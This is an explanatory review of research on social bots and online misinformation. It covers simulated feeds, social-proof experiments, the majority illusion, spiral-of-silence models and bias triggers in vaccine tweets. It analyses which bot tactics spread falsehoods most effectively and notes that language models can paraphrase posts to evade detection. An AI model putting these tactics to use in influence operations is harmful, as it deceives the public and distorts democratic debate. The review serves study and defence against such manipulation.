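The newer botnets that comment under popular posts reach those posts' readers because the platform shows replies below the post. Likes from other fake accounts can move a reply higher up. A fake account can also mention someone by username, and the platform usually notifies that person, even if they have never heard of the account. If they reply to the post or repost it, their own followers may see it.

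Fake accounts can also attract replies. The Insider reports that one network of pro-Republican bots received 123,000 replies and 4.7 million views in total. These totals don't show how many different people were involved, or whether some replies came from other bots.

Paid verification can make an operator's replies more visible under popular posts. X sells a blue check mark as part of a subscription and places subscribers' replies higher in discussions. On the old Twitter, the mark meant that the company had confirmed who owned a prominent account, and some readers still associate it with a confirmed identity. The cost makes paid verification more suitable for a few prominent accounts than for thousands of bots that only like other posts.

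X also pays some subscribers according to how much attention their posts attract from other subscribers. This gives people with no political aims a reason to spread false stories, and an angry correction can earn them as much as agreement. To measure how many fake accounts respond to this incentive, researchers would have to compare what accounts posted before and after they became eligible for payment.

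### A simulated feed

Researchers struggle to test how much fake accounts change what people see, because they can't ethically flood real feeds with falsehoods and platforms share little data. Truong, Lou and others in Menczer's group therefore simulated a platform with a program called SimSoM in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (2024).

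They started with a real network of 10,006 Twitter accounts, based on data from June 2017, in which each account followed about 180 others on average. All of these users had shared links to news, including at least one link to a low-quality source, so they form a community that is already receptive to misinformation. The researchers then added about 500 fake accounts, which could equally represent bots, cyborgs or trolls. The simulation repeats three steps:

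1. The program picks an account at random.
2. Half the time, the account writes a new post. Otherwise, it reposts something from its feed.
3. The program adds the post to the feeds of the account's followers. Each feed holds only the 15 most recent posts, so older ones drop out.

The short feed represents limited attention. Truong and colleagues based its length on how far people scrolled in about 10 million sessions on the Tumblr app in 2016. The information load is the proportion of new posts in the second step. When the load is high, new posts arrive quickly and push good ones out of the feed before many people have reposted them.

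Each post in the model has a quality, which stands for properties such as accuracy and originality, and an appeal, meaning how strongly it tempts people to repost it. The early version of the model, described in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), calls appeal "fitness". It assumes that a human post's fitness equals its quality, while a bot's post has no quality but can still have high fitness. People in the model try to share good posts, and bots exploit this with posts that seem better than they are.

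The 2024 version treats the quality of a human post as unrelated to its appeal. The researchers had found only a weak relationship between a source's reliability and the number of retweets in 110,224 tweets about the coronavirus that linked to news.

Suppose a feed holds ten posts, two from bots with a fitness of 0.9 each and eight from people with an average fitness of 0.4. In the early version, the chance of reposting a particular post is its fitness divided by the total fitness of the feed. The bots' posts have a combined fitness of 1.8 and the people's posts 3.2, so any post that gets reposted has a 36% chance (1.8 ÷ 5.0) of being from a bot, although bots wrote only 20% of the feed.

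The published version includes two more influences, so the chance of reposting a post is

(appeal × engagement × recency) ÷ (the sum of the same product for every post in the feed).

Engagement is the number of times that accounts the person follows have shared the post. Recency falls with the post's age *t* as exp(−0.4 × *t*^0.4), quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose the ten posts in the example are equally recent, but accounts the person follows have shared each bot post four times and each human post once. The extra shares raise the bot posts' total weight from 1.8 to 7.2 and the chance of reposting one of them to 7.2 ÷ 10.4, or 69%, even though the posts are no more appealing than before.

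### What fake accounts did to the simulated feeds

Truong and colleagues gave the fake accounts three tactics, each with its own setting:

- **Infiltration** is the chance that any particular person follows any particular fake account.
- **Deception** is the chance that a fake account's post has the maximum appeal of 1. The average appeal of a human post is about 0.17, so such a post is about six times as likely to win a repost if engagement and recency are equal.
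- **Flooding** is the number of times a fake account shares each message, which makes the message look more popular.

The researchers measured the average quality of all the posts in people's feeds and compared it with the same network without fake accounts.

| Tactics | Infiltration | Average quality, as a share of quality without fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration alone | 10% | Less than 50% |
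| Maximum deception | 1% | About 70% |
| 64-fold flooding | 1% | Less than 70% |
| Infiltration with either maximum deception or 64-fold flooding | 10% | 40% |
| All three | 10% | 30% |

Infiltration did the most damage, but 10% is a more extreme setting than it sounds. With 500 fake accounts, the average person follows about 50 of them, more than a fifth of all the accounts they follow. Each fake account has about 1,000 followers in a community of 10,000 people. By comparison, the fox8 bots averaged 74 followers, and the bots in the 2011 Facebook experiment each made about 30 real friends. An operator who targets a small community could get closer to 10%, but few botnets that researchers have described come near it across a whole platform.

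In the 2019 version of the model, quality dropped abruptly when infiltration reached about 1%, and beyond that point it made little difference how appealing the bots' posts were. The published version reports no such threshold, most likely because the two versions used different networks. In 2019, the researchers added 1,000 bots to an artificial network in which a typical person followed only three other people. At 1% infiltration, that person also followed about ten bots, so bots outnumbered humans among the accounts supplying the feed by more than three to one. In the published version, 1% infiltration means following about five fake accounts and 180 real ones.

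Lou and colleagues describe the threshold as bots getting "as little as 1% of the humans" to follow them, which is easy to misread. In their model, each bot gets a different random 1%, so with 1,000 bots, almost everyone follows at least one. The finding therefore doesn't mean that a false story can take over a platform after fooling one user in a hundred.

The simulation also records who sees a post without reposting it, which researchers can seldom do on a real platform. Exposures outnumbered reposts by roughly ten to one. Among posts with between 10 and 1,000 reposts, a tenfold increase in reposts came with about 6.3 times as many exposures for fake accounts' posts, but only 3.6 times as many for real users' posts. Exposures probably grow more slowly than reposts because later reposts increasingly reach people who have already seen the message. If the difference between fake and real accounts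 also exists on real platforms, two stories with the same number of reposts may have reached audiences of quite different sizes.

### Why targeting popular users can do less harm

Operators sometimes target users with many followers, whose reposts reach large audiences. But when Truong and colleagues made these users more likely to follow the fake accounts, without changing the total number of follows those accounts received, average quality fell less than with random targeting.

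Targeting popular users is less effective than targeting users at random because each feed holds only 15 posts. Once fake posts fill a popular user's feed, further ones only displace one another, and the user can repost just one at a time. Random targeting spreads the fake posts over thousands of feeds, where they can still displace better posts. The researchers found that targeting users on one side of politics was also less effective, because the posts circulated inside a tightly connected group and went out of date before they reached the rest of the network.

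Popular accounts also made the network more vulnerable. Quality fell further in networks with them than in versions the researchers had rewired to remove them. Users with many followers tend to follow many accounts too, so good posts collect in the same few feeds and push one another out, while fake posts spread at random face less competition in other feeds.

The result about targeting holds only for heavy infiltration, which the researchers set at 10%. In the 2019 version, when infiltration was below 1%, targeting popular users was slightly more harmful than random targeting, mainly when people wrote few new posts and reposted a lot. An operator with a modest number of followers would therefore lose little by targeting popular users.

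Average quality may also be the wrong measure of an operator's success. An operator who wants to make a whole community's feeds worse should spread fake accounts widely, but one who wants to make a single story famous may need only one well-placed repost. *A Russian fake news ring was struggling then it targeted USAID* (Oremus and Jiménez, 2025) describes an analysis of 135 posts by the Matryoshka network. Of these, 134 got little attention, and most of their likes and shares came from bots. The other, a fake news video about the US Agency for International Development, spread widely after Elon Musk reposted it. Experts told the reporters that this one success probably made the whole campaign worthwhile for its funders.

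### How far the model resembles a real platform

Truong and colleagues point out that the model is consistent with studies of Twitter, some of which found that false stories spread as widely as true ones and some that they spread more widely. This is only modest support, because the model can match either finding if its settings are changed. In the 2019 version, low infiltration and deception produced the first pattern and higher settings produced the second. The group had earlier tried to explain the spread of low-quality posts through information overload alone, but retracted that paper after finding an error in the analysis. Without bots, the corrected model could not make low-quality posts as popular as high-quality ones.

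The simulation probably overstates the damage because it leaves out how platforms and users adapt. The simulated platform never removes a fake account or changes its ranking in response to an attack. Real platforms do respond, if unevenly. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) describes how X spent 24 hours posting updates on its campaign against AI-generated spam, as the spam changed and the company tried to counter it. The simulated users never unfollow an account that keeps posting falsehoods, and they choose what to repost by the same rule throughout. Truong and colleagues defend the fixed network by arguing that people are slow to unfollow accounts, which is reasonable for one news story but less so for a campaign that lasts months.

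The model also assumes that each exposure to a message has the same effect on the chance of a repost. For some kinds of harmful information, people may need to see a message from several sources before they pass it on. In that case, a few scattered fake accounts would spread it less than the model predicts, while a group of fake accounts connected to the same person could spread it more.

Other omissions could make the model understate what fake accounts can do. The simulated feeds contain only posts shared by accounts the person follows, whereas real platforms increasingly recommend posts from strangers. On such a platform, a fake account might reach people without any followers if enough other accounts engage with its posts. The model can't test this because it counts engagement only from accounts the person follows. Ten thousand bought likes from strangers would have no effect in the simulation,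 but a real platform might use them to decide whom to show the post to next.

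## How false popularity changes people's judgement

Fake likes, views and followers can bring a post to more people and affect how those people judge it. Social proof is the tendency to treat other people's apparent choices as evidence of what is true or good. It is often sensible, as when a visitor to an unfamiliar city relies on other diners' knowledge by picking a busy restaurant over an empty one. But anyone who can fake a crowd can exploit this tendency. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani, 2025) mentions claques, groups hired to applaud or heckle at theatres, and shill bidders, who place fake bids at auctions to raise the price.

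### Why the members of a crowd must be independent

A crowd often judges better than its average member because people who form their opinions separately make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. This effect is called the wisdom of crowds. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether a story is true. The majority of 25 independent people will be right about 85% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if 100 of those 101 people copy the first one, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, the same as one person alone.

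Fake accounts do more damage than copying because they all support the answer their operator chooses. If an operator adds 30 votes for the wrong answer to the votes of the 101 independent people, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, even though fewer than a quarter of the votes are fake. The same 30 votes would make almost no difference if each person had a 90% chance of being right. A botnet can therefore change the apparent majority view most easily when real opinion is closely divided.

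Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI swarms could make this problem worse. Readers may discount a hundred identical posts, but if each is worded differently, the posts look like separate judgements. They are describing a risk, and the evidence that fake popularity affects real choices comes mainly from experiments on simpler signals, such as download counts and votes.

### Experiments with songs, comments and news

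On a real platform, it is hard to tell whether people like a post because it is popular or would have liked it anyway. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, separated these possibilities by running the same experimental music market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, who could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

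Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's appeal without social influence. They randomly assigned the other participants to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so differences between the worlds could come only from chance and people's influence on one another.

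In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular than among people who chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later wrote in *The New York Times Magazine* (2007) that one song ranked 26th among independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another.

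The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order, then in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Both inequality and unpredictability increased in the second version. That version is closer to a social media feed, where popular posts get a better position as well as a higher count. The comparison can't show how much of the increase came from position alone.

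The counts in that experiment were genuine. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed 12,207 participants false counts, which inverted the songs' popularity so that unpopular songs looked like hits. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, as new listeners downloaded the supposed hits and neglected the supposed failures, but the very best songs regained their popularity.

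Fake votes on comments are similar to bought likes. In *Social Influence Bias*, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news-sharing website whose users voted comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive one fake up-vote, one fake down-vote or no fake vote. The first person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first person to see a comment with no fake vote. By the end, comments with a fake up-vote had ratings 25% higher on average.

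Fake down-votes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them with up-votes. If people respond to bots in the same way, it is easier to make something look good than bad. The experiment tested only one vote per comment, so it doesn't show whether many votes would have a larger effect or make users suspicious.

In *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation*, Mihai Avram, Nicholas Micallef, Sameer Patil and Filippo Menczer (2020) used an online game that imitates a news feed. More than 8,500 players saw articles from reliable and low-credibility sources, each with a randomly chosen engagement count. When the count was higher, players were more likely to like or share a low-credibility article and less likely to ask for a fact-check.

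Because the counts were random, the articles' own appeal cannot explain the result. But the players may have been more careful than usual because they knew the game taught people to recognise unreliable news, or less careful because sharing an article there had no consequences. The study also measured what players did with an article, not whether they believed it.

These experiments show that fake signals can change quick, low-stakes choices, but they do not show lasting change in political belief. Someone who downloads a song because others have loses little if it is dull, and has no earlier loyalty to give up. A voter who sees a popular post attacking a favourite candidate can weigh it against years of other information. To measure a lasting effect, researchers would have to ask people about their political views again weeks or months after showing them the false counts.

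### Following a crowd of known bots

People might ignore a crowd if they knew it consisted of bots. Verginer and colleagues tested this with 1,997 participants, each of whom played a game against 20 scripted bots. They told one group that the other players were bots and let the rest believe they were playing against people.

In each of 11 rounds, players chose to "cooperate" or "defect", and whichever option fewer players chose paid more. The share of bots cooperating rose gradually from 10% in the first round to 90% in the last. Participants would have earned the most by cooperating at first and defecting later. Half of them moved in that direction, 30% did the opposite and cooperated more often once most of the bots were cooperating, and 20% did not change.

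Verginer and colleagues interpret the 30% as people who followed the majority at a cost to themselves. This is weak evidence of herding, because the method would also classify someone who tossed a coin in every round as a follower more than a third of the time. Such a player will often cooperate more in the later rounds by chance. The researchers also deliberately made the payment rule hard to see, so some participants may not have understood it.

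People who knew about the bots held different beliefs about their opponents than people who didn't, but the two groups' choices differed by only about one percentage point on average. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of ten points. Labels on bot accounts might therefore do little to change behaviour, although a game for money is very different from a political argument, where people may care more about who is speaking.

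### Why false popularity often fades

According to *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019), a false lead in popularity lasts only if it persuades enough new people to maintain it. If 80% of people so far have chosen the worse of two options, at least 80% of the next people must choose it too. If fewer do, its share falls, the next group sees a weaker signal, and the lead shrinks further.

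In his example, only 15% of people would choose option A without knowing what others chose, but by chance 95% of the first group choose it. Later groups compromise between their own preference and what they see, so the second group chooses A 55% of the time, halfway between 15% and 95%. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share is now 75%. The third group then chooses A 45% of the time, halfway between 15% and 75%. A's overall share keeps falling towards 15%, even though social influence affects every later group.

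Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier experiments and found that the better option was regaining popularity in every one, including the music markets. Most had ended too early to show a full recovery, so he ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices. The better option eventually took a stable lead in every trial.

One of the studies he reanalysed is Solomon Asch's experiment from the 1950s, in which people had to say which of three lines matched another. The answer was obvious, but each participant first heard several actors give the same wrong answer. Participants repeated it 37% of the time. When just one other person gave the right answer, the figure dropped to 9%. A single dissenter therefore removed most of the majority's influence, at least on a question that people could check with their own eyes.

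Errors can also fade when people don't follow others closely enough to sustain them. In theory, a few identical early choices can start an information cascade, in which each person rationally ignores their own evidence and copies the people before them. An experiment by Jacob Goeree and colleagues (2007) tested this with two urns that held different mixtures of red and blue balls. Participants privately drew a ball and guessed which urn it came from, knowing all the earlier guesses. Those guesses influenced them, but enough participants trusted their own ball to stop wrong guesses from taking over.

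This is good evidence that a single burst of fake likes cannot make an unappealing post permanently popular, but it is less reassuring about a botnet that stays active. In van de Rijt's example, if an operator keeps adding fake choices so that A's displayed share remains at 95%, each new group will go on choosing A 55% of the time instead of 15%, and the correction will start only when the fake support stops growing.

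Van de Rijt also limits his argument to situations where people can easily see the less popular option. A ranking algorithm can break that condition by moving unpopular posts out of sight. By "better" he means the option most people would choose on their own, whether or not it is true, so if a false story is more appealing than the correction, self-correction will favour the false story.

### How a minority can look like a majority

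People can misjudge what others think even without false counts, because the people they know are not a random sample. Suppose two well-connected people in a group of ten hold a certain view. Each of the other eight knows both of them and one other person. So for all eight, two of their three contacts hold the view, although only two people in the group of ten do.

Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015) named this effect in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*. It arises partly because well-connected people appear in more contact lists. In the group of ten, the two who hold the view have eight contacts each and the others have three, so the average is four. The two make up 20% of the group but fill 40% of the places in the group's contact lists (0.20 × 8 ÷ 4). The rest of the effect comes from who knows whom. Since the two don't know each other, all of their places are in the lists of the other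 eight, where they make up two thirds of the contacts.

The illusion is strongest when popular people hold the rare view and most of their contacts have few connections. Lerman and colleagues found that in artificial networks of 10,000 people with a few very popular members, a trait held by only 5% of the network could be held by most of the contacts of 60% to 80% of people. In a real network of political blogs, a trait held by 20% of the blogs could be held by most of the contacts of 60% to 70% of them. The illusion was weaker among physicists who had written papers together, because well-connected physicists tended to work with one another.

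These figures show how large the illusion can become, not how often it happens, because the researchers chose who held the trait and moved it towards well-connected members. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) gives a similar hypothetical example using a real karate club with 34 members. If eight particular members held an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 would find that at least half of their friends held it.

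For an operator, the number of fake accounts matters less than where they are in the network. Half a million bots that mostly follow one another don't make a claim look popular to anyone else, but a few popular accounts that repeat a fringe claim can make it look common to thousands of people. Those popular accounts may belong to real people who sincerely believe the claim.

### The spiral of silence

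In Asch's experiment, most people resisted the wrong majority if just one other person answered honestly. A false majority therefore has more influence when the people who disagree with it keep quiet. In 1974, the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that they do so in a "spiral of silence". People who think they are outnumbered stop speaking because they fear isolation. Their view then seems even rarer, so more of the people who share it stop speaking too. The apparent consensus can end up being the opinion of a minority that speaks more.

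Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of twelve political forums on Reddit. They asked whether people would post their opinions on divisive topics that other members considered acceptable to discuss, and received 439 responses. People who thought they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time and were half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority. They were also less likely to vote for posts that expressed the minority view, so vote counts can understate support for that view even when none of the votes are fake.

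In a survey, forum members said they were more willing to voice minority opinions in forums they considered diverse, and less willing in forums with stricter moderation. The survey asked people only once what they would do, so it can show that some would stay silent, but not that members fall silent in response to one another. To observe such a spiral of silence, researchers would have to follow a forum over time.

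Social bots could start such a process by making one side look larger than it is. Fear of isolation does not silence them, and an operator can keep them posting for as long as the campaign lasts.

### How few planted accounts can tip a simulated network

In *Are social bots a real threat?*, Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) simulated the spiral of silence and found that bots making up 2% to 4% of a network could be enough to tip the apparent consensus in two out of three cases. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021) describe the model's rules in detail in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, where they apply them to a network divided into communities.

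Each simulated person is for or against something and never changes sides. What changes is their confidence, which determines whether they speak. At each step, the program looks at the person's contacts who are speaking and calculates

(supporters − opponents) ÷ (supporters + opponents).

The model adds the result to the person's confidence. Someone with two speaking supporters and four speaking opponents gets (2 − 4) ÷ 6, or about −0.33. If one supporter stops speaking, the next result is (1 − 4) ÷ 5, or −0.6, so confidence falls faster. Once confidence drops below a personal limit, that person also stops speaking and no longer counts as a supporter for anyone else.

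The finding that 2% to 4% can be enough applies to a highly polarised population and depends on the bots' positions and on how densely people are connected. Cabrera and colleagues start with two sides of equal size, so without bots each side should win about half the time by chance. The bots therefore raise their side's chances from about 50% to about 67%, which is a smaller effect than "winning two times out of three" suggests.

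Cabrera and colleagues also found that people in the minority are more likely to keep speaking in a network with many small, loosely connected communities, because they can find support close by. Real social networks often have such communities, which Ross and colleagues left out, so it may be harder for a few bots to silence one side everywhere. But when fewer than about 30% of people held the minority view, it almost disappeared from the discussion even without bots.

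A second simulation produced a much higher threshold. Carragher, Ng and Carley (2023), in *Simulation of Stance Perturbations*, gave each simulated person a stance between −1 and 1 and started everyone at 1. They then took control of some accounts and used them to pull the others towards −1. In networks of 80 accounts, the average stance moved rapidly only when the controlled accounts made up more than 20% to 25% of the network.

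The thresholds differ mainly because the planted accounts have different tasks. In the model by Ross and colleagues, the population is already divided, and the bots only have to discourage one side from speaking, without changing anyone's mind. In the model by Carragher and colleagues, everyone starts in agreement, and the planted accounts have to convert them.

Converting people is also difficult because, in the second model, they pay less attention to accounts that disagree with them. A planted account that takes an extreme position loses influence, so it has to move back towards the majority to rebuild it before trying again. The most effective tactic was for each account to adjust its position according to its influence over the people closest to it, instead of trying to move the whole network at once.

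Even 20% to 25% may be too low for a real botnet. The researchers obtained that range by taking over the most influential accounts in the network. Ng compares these accounts to Taylor Swift, who can encourage her fans to vote. Newly registered bots with a few dozen followers have much less influence. Carragher and colleagues also found that planted accounts were less successful in larger networks, and their largest network had only 150 accounts.

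They point out that their range matches an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which about 25% of a group had to commit to a new use of language before the others adopted it. But people lose little by switching to a new word when others use it, whereas a political opinion may be tied to their friends, party or religion. The match is therefore weak evidence of how many bots it would take to change political views.

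Another simulation, in Keijzer and Mäs's *The strength of weak bots*, suggests that bots can spread a false belief more effectively when their direct influence is limited. People who moved only slightly towards the bots' position stayed similar enough to their friends to keep influencing them, and so passed the belief to others the bots never reached. Strong influence could cut the bots' contacts off from everyone else.

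All these models depend on rules for how people respond to disagreement, which researchers have little real data to check. Carragher and colleagues cite a finding by Ng and others that only about 1% of Twitter users changed their stance on the coronavirus vaccine over a year. A simulation in which a whole network changes sides within 200 steps is therefore a poor guide to how quickly real opinions change.

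## How bots exploit repetition, prior belief and emotion

Bots can help a false claim even when readers ignore how many accounts have shared it. Readers may be swayed because they have seen the claim before, want to believe it, feel angry about it, or don't stop to ask whether it is true. Psychologists have studied these influences in experiments, mostly without bots, so the results show what bot operators could exploit. The evidence on whether bots do exploit these influences, and whether this works, comes from weaker studies of tweets.

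### Repetition

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to find repeated statements more believable than new ones. In a typical experiment, people read a list of statements and then, minutes to weeks later, judge the truth of a longer list that mixes those statements with new ones. On average, they rate the statements they have already seen as truer. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Alice Dechêne and colleagues estimated the difference at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Researchers have found the effect with trivia and with fake news headlines, and in people of differing cognitive ability.

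The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. If this were the only cause, repetition would mainly affect judgements of the repeated statement and similar ones. In *Illusory implications*, Mikell and Powell (2025) tested whether repetition also changes what people infer. They wrote 24 false statements about history and paired each with a related statement that it either implied or ruled out. For example, the false claim that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903 implies that it took place during both world wars. The false claim that no American astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986 rules out the actual loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

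Participants read some of the false claims after a warning that the list mixed true and false items, and later rated the related statements. Familiarity might explain why they became more willing to believe in a wartime Tour de France, but it can't easily explain why they became more doubtful about Columbia, because it should only make statements seem truer.

Ratings moved slightly in the implied direction in all three experiments. In an analysis that sorted answers into "true" and "false", the effect would raise the share of people accepting an implied statement from 50% to about 57% in the first two experiments and 53% in the last. The last experiment, which had the strictest warnings and checks, found a small effect in its main analysis, but the margin of error in the true-or-false analysis included zero.

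Mikell and Powell conclude that people partly believe an idea just by considering it. However, their participants had little reason to care about cycling history and gave their ratings soon after reading. A voter who has followed a politician for years has much more prior knowledge to weigh against a false claim about that politician.

Automation allows a claim to be repeated many times with little effort. *AI-driven disinformation* cites research in which bots were up to 66 times as active as ordinary users, and in which they produced nearly a third of the posts in some disputes while making up under 1% of participants. But the illusory truth effect requires the same person to see the claim more than once. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of reaching a particular reader. The reader's chance of seeing the claim at least twice is about 1.7% with 20 copies and about 60% with 200.

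This calculation assumes that copies reach people independently. In a closed botnet, hardly anyone sees a copy, and accounts that share followers keep reaching the same people. Each extra copy also increases belief by less. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times and found that the second encounter increased belief the most. An operator therefore gains more by reaching many people twice than by reaching a few people fifty times.

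Language models could help bot operators disguise repetition. In a small experiment that Mikell and Powell review, Rita Silva and colleagues found that reading a statement also made a paraphrase of it seem truer. If this holds for political claims, an operator can vary the wording to avoid detection and still benefit from repetition.

### Prior belief

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, accept and remember what fits one's existing beliefs. William Hart and colleagues (2009) combined 91 studies in which people chose what to read, and found that people preferred information that matched their views by 0.36 standard deviations. Motivated reasoning is a related tendency to reason towards a conclusion one wants to be true.

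Motivated reasoning is hard to demonstrate, because unbiased people with different beliefs also judge the same story differently. Suppose one voter thinks there is a 70% chance that a candidate takes bribes, and another thinks the chance is 20%. Both read a report that is twice as likely to appear if the candidate takes bribes. If both voters apply the rules of probability correctly, they will still disagree, with the first now putting the chance at 82% and the second at 33%.

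Party loyalty also influences judgements of truth less than people often assume. For *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Gordon Pennycook, Ziv Epstein and colleagues showed about 1,000 Americans a mix of true and false political headlines. Participants asked to judge accuracy called true headlines accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but called headlines that suited their party accurate only 10 points more often than headlines that didn't.

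Bot operators use prior belief mainly to choose an audience. Scientific American's *Biases Make People Vulnerable to Misinformation Spread by Social Media*, an essay by Menczer's group at Indiana University, describes how bots find receptive people without detailed profiles of them. The bots attract a candidate's supporters by posting under the candidate's hashtag or by mentioning and retweeting the candidate. They then retweet articles that match chosen keywords, such as an opponent's name, and come from low-credibility sources.

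The Indiana researchers found that Twitter accounts that shared misinformation during the 2016 American election were almost completely cut off from fact-checkers' corrections. The most active of them, including several bots, retweeted one another almost exclusively. Supporters in such a group may readily pass on a false story about an opponent. But many of them already dislike the opponent, so the story's popularity among them is weak evidence that it has changed anyone's mind.

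Prior belief may also help bots pass as human. People tend to assume that accounts they disagree with are bots. In an experiment with 619 participants, *Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) found that partisan leanings explained systematic errors in telling bots from humans. If people are also less suspicious of accounts they agree with, a bot aimed at a receptive group is both more persuasive and harder to notice.

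### Sharing without thinking about accuracy

When Pennycook and his colleagues asked other participants whether they would consider sharing the headlines, rather than whether the headlines were accurate, the pattern reversed. Participants were 19 percentage points more willing to share headlines that suited their party, but only 6 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones. One false headline claimed that more than 500 members of a "migrant caravan" had been arrested with suicide vests. Of the Republicans asked about its accuracy, 16% thought it was accurate, but 51% of those asked about sharing it would consider doing so.

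Some of these people may have wanted to spread a story they knew was false, but many may not have considered whether it was true. To separate the two, the researchers ran another experiment in which people rated each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. Sharing of false headlines fell by 51%, and the researchers attribute this part of the original sharing to inattention to accuracy. Another 33% came from people who believed the headlines, and 16% from people who were willing to share headlines they had just rated as inaccurate.

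The 51% is probably too high, because people who have just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to say they would share it. The experiment also relied on people's stated intentions to share. Gizem Ceylan, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2023) argue instead that frequent users share out of habit, because platforms have rewarded them with attention. These users might keep sharing false stories even after a reminder about accuracy.

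Scientific American's *Information Overload Helps Fake News Spread, and Social Media Knows It* argues that people can't process all the material they see, so their biases determine what they pay attention to, and that malicious operators use bots to exploit this. The argument is plausible, but the paper about information overload that Menczer's group retracted can no longer be used to support it.

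Bots lack followers, but their operators can benefit when inattentive users repost the bots' stories. A person who reposts a story without believing it still shows it to friends, who may find it more believable the next time they see it.

### Negative and moral emotion

The best experiment on negative language comes from the American news site Upworthy, which randomly showed readers different headlines for the same story between 2013 and 2015 to see which attracted more clicks. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed about 105,000 of these headlines, which received 5.7 million clicks from 370 million displays. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word increased the click rate by 2.3%. Since about 1.5% of displays led to a click, that is roughly 35 more clicks per 100,000 displays.

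This gain is tiny for one headline but worthwhile for an operator who publishes thousands. However, it is a gain in clicks, and a person may click on an alarming headline because they doubt it. There is some evidence that emotion also affects belief. Cameron Martel, Pennycook and David Rand (2020) found that people told to rely on their emotions were more likely to believe false headlines.

The evidence on moral emotion is less secure. William Brady and colleagues (2017) studied 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each word that was both moral and emotional, such as "shame", was associated with about 20% more retweets. But tweets with such words may differ in other ways, including who wrote them. Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn (2021) tried the same method on other collections of tweets and got inconsistent results. They also showed that the method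 could produce absurd findings, such as a link between retweets and the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared.

Automation lets an operator try many angry wordings and repeat the ones that attract responses. But people may resist emotional appeals from machines. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) predicts that emotional or moral reasons will influence Reddit users less when they come from bots than when they come from humans, and that logical reasons will influence them more. A bot that passes for a person would presumably avoid this disadvantage.

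### Eight bias triggers in vaccine tweets

The most direct attempt to test whether bots use these biases is a study of vaccine misinformation by Ng, Zhou and Carley, which Ng revisits in her 2026 thesis. They collected about 1.77 million tweets by bots and 1.78 million by humans from July 2020 to July 2021. They used a program to search the tweets for "triggers", features they expected to activate one of eight biases.

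To design and test the program's rules, two trained annotators labelled 800 tweets, and a third person settled disagreements. The table shows how often the two annotators agreed and how often the program matched the final label. It combines the figures for affect and negativity.

| Trigger | What the program looked for | Annotators agreed | Program matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily | The author shares tweets from people with the same affiliation | 99% | 50% |
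| Authority | The author tags, mentions or is an authority | 60% | 62% |
| Availability | The author retweets or quotes the same tweet at least three times | 67% | 83% |
| Illusory truth | The author posts at least three tweets that are 80% similar or more | 97% | 67% |
| Affect | The tweet has at least three emotion words, or an image or video | 69% | 54% |
| Negativity | The tweet has at least two negative words | 69% | 54% |
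| Cognitive dissonance | The author's stance changes to match the majority of the accounts they interact with | Not reported | Not reported |
| Confirmation | The author posts three tweets in a row with the same stance, or one tweet with two such sentences | 33% | 61% |

About 80% of bot tweets contained at least one trigger, compared with 46% of human tweets. On average, bots used triggers 4.7 times as much as humans, though this ratio varied widely.

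Ng and her colleagues then compared tweets with and without each trigger. Bot tweets with a cognitive dissonance trigger had 6% more likes and 9% more retweets than those without. Emotional or negative wording was associated with increases of up to 4%, and confirmation triggers with increases of up to 3%. But bot tweets with an availability trigger had 28% fewer likes and 34% fewer retweets, and those with an authority trigger had 22% fewer likes and 25% fewer retweets. In human tweets, most triggers made little difference, but tweets with authority triggers had more retweets.

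At face value, exploiting biases often fails to increase retweets. If a bot tweet would otherwise get 100 retweets, a cognitive dissonance trigger would bring it to 109, and an availability trigger would reduce it to 66. These two triggers were the most common combination in bot tweets, and together they would result in about 72 retweets if their effects multiply. The researchers suggest that readers treat repeated retweeting as spam, and that many people distrusted official authorities during the pandemic.

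### What the trigger study measured

Finding a trigger in a tweet does not show that it biased a reader. The confirmation rule, for example, tests whether an author's tweets are consistent with each other. Three anti-vaccine tweets in a row confirm a reader's beliefs only if the reader already distrusts vaccines, and the study did not measure what readers believed.

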